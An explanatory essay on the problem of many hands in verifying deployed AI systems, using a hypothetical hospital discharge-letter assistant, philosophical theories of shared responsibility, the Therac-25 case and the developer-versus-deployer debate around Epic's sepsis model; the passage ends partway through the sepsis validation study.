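# The problem of many hands in verifying deployed AI behavior

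## The organizations behind a deployed AI system and what each can check

The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person or organization responsible for an outcome that many contributed to. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in government, where many officials contribute to each decision. It also arises wherever several organizations build something together.

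Most AI products are now the work of several organizations. In early machine learning, a single organization, often a single researcher, usually collected the data, trained the model and tested it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a present-day app that summarizes doctors' visits. One organization trains a general language model, a second adapts it, and two hospitals supply the data for the adaptation. Such a chain makes it hard to assign blame after a failure. Even before any failure, each organization can check its own part carefully while nobody checks that the finished product behaves as it should.

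### Five parties and a hospital

A hypothetical hospital uses an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened on the ward and what should happen next. The assistant writes each draft from the patient's record, and a hospital doctor signs it. The assistant must never name a drug that is not in the record.

Five organizations are involved in the hospital's AI product. The developer trained the language model. The host runs the model on its servers and sells access to it. The integrator, a software vendor, built the product by adding instructions and a connection to the hospital's records. The hospital is the deployer, which means it uses the product on real people. The auditor, an outside firm, examined the product once before launch and wrote a report.

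| Party | What it controls | What it can observe | What it typically tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training, and the release of new model versions | Its own tests and its own service; rarely what passes through another company's servers | The model by itself: general ability, harmful answers |
| Host | The machines, the software that runs the model, the versions on sale | Traffic and errors; the text of requests where its terms allow | Speed, reliability, security, misuse |
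| Integrator | Instructions, the data that reaches the model, filters on its answers | Its own additions and test cases; live use only where the contract allows | The product on sample cases |
| Deployer | Who uses the product, on which patients, and who reviews the drafts | Real records, letters and complaints; little of what lies upstream | A sample of letters, and whether staff find them useful |
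| Auditor | Its own examination, and no part of the product | What the client shows it, on the days of the audit | Documents, interviews, sometimes a sample of outputs |

One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does by both training a model and running ChatGPT on it. In hospitals, different organizations tend to fill them. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analyzed a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals and estimated that 34% generate discharge summaries with AI. Of those, 67% get the tool solely from their records software vendor.

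The University Medical Centre Groningen in the Netherlands tried out a chain almost exactly like this one in April 2025. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026) tested a tool from Epic, the hospital's records vendor, that sent notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model on Microsoft's cloud. Epic chose the model, and the hospital's researchers could not substitute another. Epic also wrote the instructions and kept their exact text confidential. The patients' notes and the finished letters stayed inside the hospital's own systems, where Epic and OpenAI could not access them, so Epic did not see what its instructions produced for these patients.

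AWS, Amazon's cloud business, copies a developer's model into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see customers' requests or the model's answers. A few developers require human review of how customers use their models. In those cases, AWS's *Data retention* terms allow AWS to keep the text for up to 30 days and do the review itself, but AWS still passes nothing to the developer. Hosts also have some influence over behavior, since researchers have measured differences between hosts that sell the same model. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of the hidden instructions that companies attach to models, points out that every organization in a chain can add instructions but can see only its own.

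### How long and how concentrated real chains are

In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) charted these relationships from public documents. They started with 36 model companies, including OpenAI, Mistral AI and Alibaba, and searched Google for each name together with words such as "partnership" or "acquisition", one month at a time from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract pairs of linked organizations from more than 13,000 documents, along with the kind and direction of each tie. After merging variant names and dropping organizations that appeared fewer than three times, they had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 ties. They counted a tie again for every month in which documents reported it, so a long and much-discussed partnership counts many times.

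In a manual check of 50 extracted records, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and four could not be checked. The sample is small, but the result suggests that the extraction is fairly reliable. The check does not cover private contracts, which never reach the web, or pages in languages other than English.

The best-connected tenth of the 3,677 companies in the network hold 80% of the established ties between companies. For ties that concern AI models, the top tenth's share is about 85%, which is as uneven as if about 28 companies shared all the ties equally and the rest of the 1,204 had none. Part of this concentration comes from the method, because the search began with 36 large model companies and so would find them at the center. The figures also count reported ties, which are a poor measure of revenue or users.

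Chain length is harder to judge from the map, which doesn't give a typical number of links between a developer and the public. The map does show how many organizations are downstream of each company. Counting all supply, including chips and cloud space, Google has 1,019 organizations within two steps downstream, Microsoft 952 and OpenAI 852. But two consecutive steps may involve different models. OpenAI distributes models through Google Cloud, and Adobe uses models from Google Cloud, but the source for Adobe's link is about Google's models. Individual cases are better evidence of chain length. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, gets OpenAI's models through a Microsoft license, and Groningen's chain had four organizations before any auditor was involved.

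For checking, the number of products a model reaches probably matters more than the exact length of the chain of organizations behind each one. A flaw in one widely sold model can appear in hundreds of products, most of which its developer will never have seen.

### What it means to verify a letter

Intended behavior is what a system should do and not do in actual use, stated precisely enough to test. "The letters should be accurate" is too vague to test. The drug rule is closer, but it still has to be spelled out: every drug name in a draft, brand or generic, must match an entry somewhere in that patient's record at the time of drafting. Even then, the rule is narrow. A draft that leaves out every drug satisfies it, and so does one that recommends penicillin to a patient whose record mentions penicillin only as an allergy. The hospital would need further rules for those cases, each with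 its own test.

Verification means gathering evidence that the system behaves as intended. With ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that a program obeys a rule, because people wrote it as a series of exact steps. A language model consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and no known way of inspecting them would show that the model never writes the wrong drug name. The practical method is to run the model many times and count the failures.

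Counting failures in test letters gives statistical evidence of how often the assistant breaks the rule. If it does so in a fraction *p* of letters, the chance that *n* independent test letters are all clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 300 letters, that chance is 5%, the usual threshold, when *p* is about 1%. A clean test of 300 letters therefore rules out a failure rate above about one in a hundred, but not a lower one. Groningen's hospital discharged 1,065 patients in the week of its study, so a failure rate of one in a hundred would mean ten or eleven letters a week listing a drug that is not in the patient's record. Testers would need about 30,000 clean letters to rule out a rate above one in ten thousand, and no sample could show that the assistant never breaks the rule.

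The integrator can improve on this by adding a conventional program that compares each drug name in the draft with the record and blocks mismatches. Engineers can verify this filter much more thoroughly than the model. But it recognizes only the names on its list, so it may miss a misspelling or a phrase like "the usual blood thinner".

All of this assumes that testers can recognize a failure. In a Groningen study by Mehri and colleagues, eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which texts a doctor had written, and reported no invented information in the AI versions. But they did not have the full patient records, and a reader without those may well miss an invented drug if it is plausible. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical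 notes and found unsupported statements in 1.47% of them. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies tested different systems and the first assessed whole summaries while the second assessed individual sentences.

Groningen's ratings also apply only to GPT-4o with Epic's instructions of that spring and the model's randomness set to zero, for Dutch summaries from one week, with one output per patient. The rated drafts were unedited, but in the hospital's later routine use doctors must review and edit the text. The study did not test whether this editing removes errors or whether doctors sign drafts that still contain them.

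### Five places where a check can be missing

A verification gap is intended behavior that no party in the chain has checked in the form that reaches users. In the hypothetical hospital, a gap can arise in several ways.

**Nobody tests the combination.** The developer tried the model on general medical questions, the vendor tried its instructions on made-up patients, and the hospital checked that the letters printed. Nobody ran the model, the instructions and real records together and compared the drug names. Good parts are not enough because, as Hopkins and colleagues explain, AI components blend like soup ingredients instead of keeping their shape like Lego bricks. The wording of instructions alone can matter a good deal. In a case from *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a doctor had changed several of a patient's drugs. The model with basic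 instructions left out medication altogether, while the one with detailed instructions mentioned the new heart drug and both blood thinners. Yet Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, cite a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% the full system. Their own search of 4,259 documents found 58 on audits of how the parts fit together, and nearly two-thirds of those propose or conceptualize a method instead of applying an existing one.

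A deployed system can change after it is tested, as when the vendor rewrites a sentence in its instructions or the host withdraws the model. Microsoft's schedule of June 2026 set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4o, the model in the Groningen study, and named GPT-5.1 as the replacement. A tool that makes the switch keeps its name and its place on the doctor's screen, but its test results describe a model it no longer uses. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, proposes tying each piece of evidence to an exact configuration and giving it an expiry date. That would at least show when evidence is out of date, though somebody would still have to pay for the new test.

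**An assumption of use is not passed on.** An assumption of use is a condition that must hold in the finished product for a supplier's test result to remain valid. Suppose the vendor tested its assistant on records with a complete, typed medication list, but one ward at the hospital keeps part of that list on scanned paper. The vendor's result does not cover that ward, and the ward has no way of knowing this if the vendor didn't pass on the condition. Epic's tool had a similar condition. It received laboratory results and details of operations only where a clinical note mentioned them, so a good summary depended on good notes. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the lack of communication between suppliers mostly to commercial confidentiality, and adds that a supplier may not know it has created a risk.

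Each party thinks another has checked. The vendor relies on the developer's published safety tests. The hospital relies on the vendor and the auditor's report, while the auditor assumes the hospital will test the product on its own records before launch. Each belief is reasonable from that party's position. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) describes a similar case, in which the supplier of a hiring tool had assessed its risks mainly through properties of the model, such as accuracy and fairness scores. When the researchers traced how information moved from the tool to a hiring decision, they found responsibilities that nobody clearly held, and a risk of over-reliance on the tool that could in practice shift to the employer.

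**A fault is found but nobody has to fix it.** A hospital pharmacist notices a letter that lists a drug the patient never took. The vendor blames the model. The developer has no contract with the hospital and cannot see the letter, the host promised only to keep its service running, and the auditor finished its work months ago. The fault still needs a repair and a second test to confirm that the repair worked. An outside assessor might notice in advance that nobody is responsible for this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) includes interview questions for an organization's leaders about who monitors the system and what would make them shut it down, but the answers do not oblige a supplier to act. The hospital may not be able to make the repair itself, because a downstream company sometimes cannot undo an upstream change without switching suppliers, as Hopkins and colleagues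 note. It can still warn its doctors or turn the assistant off.

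## Who is responsible when many people contribute to a failure

Suppose one of the hospital's letters lists a blood thinner that the patient never took. The family doctor prescribes it, and the patient has a serious bleed. The developer, the host, the vendor and the hospital all contributed to the letter, and the auditor had examined the product that wrote it. Philosophers and political theorists studied cases like this long before language models existed, mostly in governments and large companies.

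### Thompson's criteria and the excuses that survive them

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, rejected the two usual ways of assigning blame in government. One is the hierarchical way, which blames whoever is at the top, here the hospital's chief executive. But that person may have been unable to prevent the outcome. Thompson also observed in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that leaders who publicly "take responsibility" tend to suffer little for it, and that the gesture often cuts short the search for other contributors.

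The collective approach is to blame the organization as a whole, which makes either every member equally guilty or nobody guilty, whatever each of them did. Thompson doesn't object to fining organizations, but he objects to stopping there, because individual members still bear much of the cost and individual officials still have to carry out the reforms.

He proposed personal responsibility instead. On this view, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it (the causal criterion) and if they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion (the volitional criterion). The causal criterion is weak on purpose. A person who meets it is one contributor among many, and not thereby the main cause or answerable for the whole outcome. To call someone's failure a main cause, we also have to judge what their job required of them.

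Assigning responsibility is mostly a matter of deciding which excuses to accept, and *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) reviews the common ones. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" usually fails. A hospital manager who approved an AI assistant without a test might say that a deputy would have signed anyway. But the deputy could say the same about the next person in line, and if the excuse works for one of them, it works for all of them and nobody is responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.

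Ignorance is a good excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives can be responsible for a slip they did not foresee if they should have known that slips of that kind were likely. The host has a fairly good excuse, since it may not know that one of its thousands of customers writes discharge letters. The vendor has a poor excuse if it reworded its instructions without running a new test, because changes in wording are known to affect which drugs a model mentions.

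People who say "I had no choice" usually had some choice. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. The captain still chooses between the two options, even though circumstances forced them on him. A hospital that cannot swap the model inside its vendor's product is in a similar position. It isn't responsible for the choice of model, but it could have delayed the launch or had a pharmacist check every drug list.

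Applied carefully, these criteria identify more people as responsible than one might expect, but Thompson admits that they have limits. After a large disaster, the individual faults are often small compared with the harm, and even added together they may not seem to match it.

### Design responsibility and its cost in extra hands

In his later papers, Thompson asks who is responsible for how the work is divided. He calls this design responsibility. An organization's structure is usually the product of many decisions over many years, and some of the people who made them have left, so looking only for the original designers would fail. Thompson therefore wants named people to watch the structure and change it, or recommend changes, when it looks likely to fail. If they neglect this duty, it is clear whom to blame, even when many others contribute to the eventual disaster.

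These overseers need independence so that they do not act under pressure, and knowledge so that they do not act in ignorance. The two requirements correspond to the two parts of the volitional criterion. They conflict because people learn how an organization actually works from colleagues inside it, and the more they rely on those colleagues, the less independent they are.

His most useful case is Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that exploded at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. A presidential commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies. BP's managers approved riskier pipes and casings than their own standards called for, Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws, and Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught some of the problems. When the rig exploded,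 the workers didn't know who was in charge.

Thompson finds a design fault in the oversight as well. Several agencies shared the job, and none had overall authority. The main one, the Minerals Management Service, had to both promote and regulate drilling. Some of its officials were corrupt, but he argues that promotion would probably have crowded out safety even if they had been honest. The government later split the agency into three. Thompson would add another body to question the experts, such as a citizens' advisory council, because regulators and drillers come from the same circles and tend to think alike.

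Thompson concedes the irony of treating a problem of many hands by creating more hands. He defends the new bodies on the grounds that oversight is their only job and they have no interest that conflicts with it. This is persuasive up to a point, but it depends on the bodies having clear boundaries. If each overseer gets its own overseer, the original problem returns one level up, and Thompson recognizes that this regress has no natural end.

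At the hospital, design responsibility might mean one named person who keeps a list of every rule for the letters, records who last tested each rule and on which version, and can stop the assistant when an entry is out of date. Overseeing the vendor and developer is harder. Thompson's cases mostly involve a government that could create an office and give it powers, but the hospital, the vendor and the developer have no common superior. The hospital's overseer can therefore demand information from the vendor only if a contract or a law provides for it.

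### Looking back and looking forward

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers, Sjoerd Zwart and their co-authors give a stricter definition of the problem in their book on moral responsibility and many hands. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they say it occurs when we can reasonably hold the collective morally responsible for an outcome but not any individual. This definition excludes cases in which the culprit is merely hard to find.

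Five companies linked by contracts may not be a collective at all. Van de Poel and colleagues allow for this with a category for groups that have no common aim but that we can reasonably expect to organize themselves to prevent harm. Their example is a manure-processing plant in the Netherlands, which involved farmers, agricultural organizations, a ministry and the European Community. The organizations behind the discharge letters fit the category fairly well, since each has its own business and all can foresee that a wrong drug name could hurt someone.

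They also distinguish several meanings of "responsible". Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern something that has already happened, while obligation and virtue concern the future. A person with an obligation ought to see to it that something happens. Virtue is the readiness to take on such obligations with good judgment.

Any of these kinds of responsibility can have a gap. For van de Poel and colleagues, whether a gap is a moral problem depends on the purpose of distributing responsibility. In the case of the patient who bled, if the purpose is to punish wrongdoing and everyone behaved reasonably, there is nobody to punish and the gap is not a problem. If the purpose is to compensate the patient, a gap is a problem whenever it leaves the patient uncompensated, even if nobody did wrong. If the purpose is to prevent the next wrong letter, a gap is a problem as soon as nobody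 has the job of checking, even before anyone is harmed.

One option they discuss for filling a gap of this last sort is to give the obligation to whoever is best placed to bring about the result. The reviewer objects that the best-placed party might do more good with its time elsewhere. They also suggest having the parties help work out a fair procedure for dividing responsibilities, reasoning that people with different moral views can still agree on one. The reviewer doubts that such an agreement is always possible. This doubt seems stronger for companies, which also have money at stake in who does the testing.

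### When a void really occurs

Can it actually happen that nobody is responsible? Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, approach the question with game theory. They call an outcome for which no individual is responsible a responsibility void, and they set three conditions for responsibility:

- **Agency.** The person can plan, act intentionally and tell right from wrong.
- **Causal contribution.** The person's act was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.
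- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable alternative with a lower probability of contributing to the outcome.

For example, suppose a committee of three at the hospital decides by majority whether to launch the assistant without testing it on the hospital's own records, and all three vote yes. The motion would still have passed, two to one, if any one member had voted no. But any two yes votes were enough to pass it and one alone was not, so every vote meets the causal condition. Each member could also have voted no, which could not have contributed to the launch. All three are therefore responsible, and there is no void.

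A responsibility void can arise when people must coordinate and can't. Braham and van Hees give the example of two friends who agree to meet, forget to say where, and go to different places. The same can happen if the vendor and the hospital each have time to check either the drug list or the allergy section, but not both, and neither knows which the other will choose. If the hospital thinks the vendor will check the drugs with probability *q*, then the allergies go unchecked with probability *q* if the hospital also checks the drugs, and the drugs go unchecked with probability 1 − *q* if it checks the allergies. When *q* is one half, both choices carry the same risk. If the vendor is equally uncertain about the hospital and both happen to check the drugs, neither had a better option, so neither is responsible for the unchecked allergies.

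The void depends heavily on that even split. If the hospital had good reason to put *q* at 80%, checking the drugs would leave a section unchecked four times as often as checking the allergies, and a hospital that checked the drugs anyway would be responsible. A phone call would remove the uncertainty. If a call was possible, we can judge the failure to make it by the same three conditions.

Braham and van Hees also prove more generally that, unless one person can force any outcome they like, no decision procedure can rule out both voids and what they call fragmentation. In fragmentation, different people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In the hospital example, the vendor might be responsible for the invented drug and the hospital for sending the letter without reading it properly. Braham and van Hees prefer fragmentation to voids, but warn that it invites people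 to dispute their share. The theorem establishes only that some possible run of the procedure has one defect or the other, so it gives no reason to expect a void after any particular accident.

Voids are much more common under other formal accounts. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count people as responsible only if, at some point, they could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. By that standard, the committee's unanimous vote *is* a void, since no member could have blocked the decision alone. The accounts differ on whether a person must have been able to prevent the outcome or only to make their own contribution to it less likely. The weaker requirement seems better for committees, because under the stronger one people could escape responsibility by voting in a group large enough that no single vote decides the outcome.

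The stricter standard can assign responsibility differently for an action and a failure to act, which matters for testing. Naumov and Tao describe the launch of American nuclear missiles, which takes an order from the president and two officers turning keys at the same moment. If the missiles fly, all three are responsible, because each could have stopped them. But nobody is responsible if the country is attacked and no missiles fly, because none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

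As with the missiles, the vendor and the hospital can each refuse to launch the assistant, so both are responsible for a bad launch. But a retest after the vendor changes the assistant's instructions requires the vendor to announce the change and the hospital to run its records through the new version. If the vendor doesn't announce the change, neither could have guaranteed a retest, so by this definition neither is responsible for the lack of one. That seems wrong in the vendor's case. Naumov and Tao note a separate form of responsibility, for "seeing to it" that something does not happen, which would apply to a president who withheld the order and to the silent vendor.

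Redistributing control can also remove a void. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example in which three factories share three lakes. Each factory must dump its waste into one of two lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill the fish. The factories act in turn. Sometimes the first two factories' choices mean that fish will die whichever lake the third picks, and at no point could any one factory have guaranteed that the fish would live. If one company owns the second and third factories, it can always save the fish and is always responsible when they die. Merging the first and second factories does not help, because one party must control enough of the later decisions to correct the earlier ones. This suggests that a hospital able to block a release after testing it is in a better position than one that only takes part in many meetings.

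### Computers, Therac-25 and four barriers to accountability

All of these models assume that we know who did what. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that computing makes this harder to establish. She described four barriers to accountability: many hands, the habit of treating "bugs" as inevitable, blaming the computer, and companies that own software while disclaiming liability for it. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, updates her argument for machine learning.

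Nissenbaum's main illustration of many hands was the Therac-25, a software-controlled radiation therapy machine. Between 1985 and 1987, it is known to have given six patients in the United States and Canada massive overdoses, and three of them died. Nissenbaum drew on an investigation by the software-safety researchers Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner. They found that one programming error could leave the machine in the wrong setting when an operator corrected an entry quickly. An earlier model had the same error, but separate hardware protections stopped it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those protections out of the Therac-25 and did not consider software errors in its safety analysis. Operators had grown used to frequent, cryptic error messages, which they could often dismiss with a single key.

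The programmer, designers, safety analysts, managers and operators all had some part in the deaths, and no single act explains them. Nissenbaum worried that when a failure has so many causes, nobody steps forward to answer for it and people come to regard it as an accident. She did not conclude that nobody was at fault.

Machine learning adds more contributors. Cooper and colleagues explain that separate groups may define the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it, and that a general-purpose model bought from another company has many contributors of its own. The developer of such a model may share the blame for a bad use if it never made clear what the model was suitable for. In the hospital's case, a developer that sold its model for "healthcare" without further limits would have a weaker defense than one that warned against using it to write medication lists without a check.

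The excuse about bugs has also become more plausible. Ordinary programs have mistakes that someone could in principle have fixed, but developers expect a statistical model to be wrong sometimes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with a tested accuracy of 94%. Its developers can attribute any wrong diagnosis to the expected 6% and call a later drop in accuracy a bug. The vendor of the discharge assistant could say the same about the blood thinner. Perhaps nobody could have predicted that particular letter, but people decided what failure rate was acceptable and whether to add a drug-name filter, and they can answer for those decisions.

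Blaming the computer is a simpler mistake. Nissenbaum compared it to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet helps cause the harm but has no intentions. Some philosophers think AI creates a new kind of responsibility gap, because the system makes choices but can't bear blame for them. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that this gap is either the problem of many hands or the older question of whether groups can be responsible agents. This seems right for the discharge letters, since people at identifiable companies chose the model, wrote the instructions and approved the launch.

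A disclaimer in a vendor's terms might state that the doctor who signs a letter is responsible for everything in it, while the vendor controls the instructions used to produce it.

To overcome these barriers, Cooper and colleagues combine Nissenbaum's argument with political scientist Mark Bovens's view of accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain its conduct to another, which can question it, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. We then have to settle who must answer to whom, for what and in which circumstances. At the hospital, the patient who bled deserves an explanation, but the hospital can give only part of one if the vendor has no duty to explain its instructions to anybody.

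### Is "many hands" mostly an excuse?

A skeptic could say that most of this is too generous to the people involved. Dozens of people contribute to an AI system harming a patient, but one manager may be responsible for a narrower failure, such as the vendor changing its instructions in March without rerunning the medication tests. Thompson himself recommends looking for these narrower failures. Perhaps nobody caused all the environmental damage from an oil spill, but particular people failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think that both Thompson and the philosopher Philip Pettit, who wrote of a "problem of no hands", were too quick to find shortfalls in individual responsibility.

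The Therac-25 case gives the skeptic considerable support. Only a few people would need to be questioned to learn why the safety analysis omitted software, or who approved removing the hardware protections. Vague reports can hide this. Thompson criticizes the commission on the September 11 attacks for saying that information "was not shared" without saying who failed to share it. Even readers who don't want to punish anyone need that detail to know which office to change.

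So the objection is right about many failures, and investigators should try the narrower description before they conclude that no one is responsible. But this works only when the narrower description names something that was somebody's job. "Nobody ran the model, the instructions and real records together" is already precise. If no contract, law or professional standard assigned that test to anyone, a more precise description will not identify who was responsible. We could still say that the vendor or the hospital *should* have seen the need for the test, and sometimes negligence will cover that failure. But each may have reasonably believed that the other had done it.

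### Why blame does not get the letters checked

Blame looks back at a failure and normally requires that someone did wrong. *The Food Warden*, a study of responsibility for safety in synthetic biology, explains that the wrong may consist in failing to meet a forward-looking responsibility. If nobody had the duty to test the finished assistant before it failed, there may be no wrongdoing to blame anyone for afterward.

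Verification is a forward-looking duty. Somebody has to arrange access to the records, a budget, staff time and the power to delay a launch before patients depend on the assistant. A court or an inquiry can decide years later that the vendor should have done more, but by then the letters will have gone out unchecked.

Blame also depends on someone noticing the failure. Suppose readers catch one invented drug in twenty. In a hospital with Groningen's 1,065 discharges a week, an assistant that invents a drug in one letter in a hundred would then cause about one complaint every two weeks. At one letter in a thousand, a complaint would come about every nineteen weeks, after roughly twenty wrong letters. The hospital would learn about one wrong letter from each complaint, but very little about the error rate.

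The prospect of blame gives people some reason to check, and Thompson wants clear individual responsibility partly because of the incentives it creates. But the incentive is weak for a company that expects the cause of a failure to be untraceable, and it doesn't help a party that lacks the access to run the test. It can even discourage testing, because a vendor that finds a fault can no longer plead ignorance. Thompson's rule against negligent ignorance removes that excuse only if the vendor's duty to test was already clear.

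A usable duty for the hospital would therefore be specific. It might require a named pharmacist to run 300 recent patient records through the assistant before launch and after every change to the model or its instructions, compare each drug name with the record, and switch the assistant off if the results are bad. The vendor would have to announce its changes in time for the test. If the pharmacist or the vendor failed to act, it would be much easier to decide whom to blame, and the question would rarely arise.

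## The case for making the developer or the deployer verify

In that example, most of the testing falls to the hospital. Hospitals have told the US government that their suppliers should do more of it, while some suppliers say a tool needs testing in the hospital that uses it. The disagreement extends well beyond medicine, but a sepsis alert sold by Epic, the records vendor whose discharge tool Groningen tried out, is an unusually well-documented medical case.

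In this debate, "developer" usually means whoever supplies the AI, including a vendor that builds a finished product. Epic counts as the developer of its sepsis alert because it built both the model and the software around it.

### The argument for the developer

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public how to hold the makers and users of AI accountable. According to its *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), commenters gave good reasons to hold the developer accountable. The developer makes the critical early decisions about a model, knows things about it that others don't, and may be best placed to manage certain risks.

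The developer's knowledge matters for testing. A hospital that tests a language model on published case reports cannot tell whether those reports, answers included, were in the model's training data, in which case a good result would mean little. The developer can at least search that data. It can also run tests that an ordinary customer can't. ARC, a nonprofit that evaluated models for dangerous abilities, told NTIA that testing a system only under the terms of its intended deployment is not enough. It wanted testers to attack the system with every generally available tool, including fine-tuning (training the model further). When a model's weights are private, the developer decides who gets that kind of access. But ARC was concerned with dangerous capabilities, and its argument is weaker for questions such as whether a discharge letter names the right drugs.

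One test by the developer can also serve every product built on the model. If 100 hospitals each review 300 discharge letters and find no invented drug, each can rule out only failure rates above about one in a hundred. If the developer reviewed all 30,000 letters and found none, it could rule out rates above about one in ten thousand for every hospital, provided the hospitals are alike.

Deployers may also lack the skill to verify a system. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, warned that small companies serving customers directly may not have "the power, access or capability" to deal with every risk. These are separate obstacles. A clinic might employ a good statistician and still be unable to see how its vendor's product works, or might see exactly what is wrong and be too small a customer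 to get it changed. Brown still gives deployers some responsibility. He wants suppliers to pass information down to them, and deployers to have a way to report problems back up to whoever can best fix them.

The American Hospital Association, which has nearly 5,000 member organizations, goes further. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), it told the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It asked for standards that would set performance measures for vendors, specify which results trigger a closer look, and require vendors to keep users informed. It argued that hospitals have trouble finding flaws in "black box" systems and that some rural hospitals have no staff for the work. Its *AHA Response to HHS RFI on AI in Health Care* (2026) added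 that developers treat parts of their algorithms as proprietary, which makes it harder for a hospital to notice when the training data doesn't match its own patients or when accuracy declines over time. The American College of Surgeons also wanted vendors to do the monitoring, Healthcare Dive reported.

But the American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to confirm that the new standards would not apply to administrative tools or to software that supports a clinician's decision. A program that drafts discharge letters for a doctor to review would probably fall into one of those categories. The vendor would then have no new duty to monitor it, and the checking would fall to the hospital, even though the association says many hospitals cannot do it.

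### The argument for the deployer

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told NTIA that regulators should focus on the organizations that deploy algorithms, because they "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society". For example, a hospital decides which patients a tool covers, what a nurse does after an alert, and whether anyone reads a draft before it goes out. Those decisions can determine whether a given model is safe or dangerous.

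Whether a system behaves as intended also depends partly on where it is used. A test run elsewhere wouldn't show how the discharge assistant handles the ward with the scanned medication lists. NTIA accepted that nobody can identify all risks before deployment, partly because companies downstream may retrain a model and people use systems in ways their makers never intended. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in its comment that audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves in a particular context. That supports testing systems where they are used. The deployer is already there, though the argument doesn't settle who should run the test.

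The deployer also has the data on outcomes. Counting the cases that a sepsis alert missed requires knowing which patients turned out to have sepsis, and that information is in the hospital's records. For the same reason, Epic could not have counted the errors in Groningen's letters.

Epic has argued along these lines for years. When it announced software for checking AI models in 2024, its senior vice president Seth Hain said the key was to enable local testing, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems*. Other suppliers have mostly resisted new duties. In comments to the FDA that Healthcare Dive compared, the device makers' group AdvaMed said that existing quality rules already provide "robust mechanisms" for surveillance, and that duplicative or prescriptive new ones could undermine patient safety and innovation. The Medical Device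 Manufacturers Association suggested that "locked" models, which don't change by themselves, may need no monitoring after sale. Neither group said that hospitals should do the monitoring, but if a tool needs it and the supplier has no duty to provide it, the job falls in practice to whoever uses the tool.

The hospitals' association and Epic, the developer, each stress what the other side knows. Each would save money if the other did the testing, which is a reason to discount their conclusions but not the facts they cite. NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, and the EU's AI Act divides duties between them. The history of Epic's sepsis alert is a better guide to what each can do in practice than either side's statements.

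### How a hospital tested Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often struggle to recognize the condition as it develops. In 2018, Epic released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from the hospital's electronic records. By 2021, Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals.

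One customer was Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, whose researchers checked the model against their own patients' outcomes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) is a retrospective study of 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, or 7%.

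Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's documents and earlier work with other health systems gave figures from 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63.

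At the cutoff Michigan Medicine had chosen, a score of 6, the model raised an alert in 6,971 hospitalizations. It missed 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%, and caught the other 843, so about one alert in eight was correct. Doctors had given antibiotics promptly anyway in all but 183 of the cases it caught, and those 183 were the patients an alert could have helped most.

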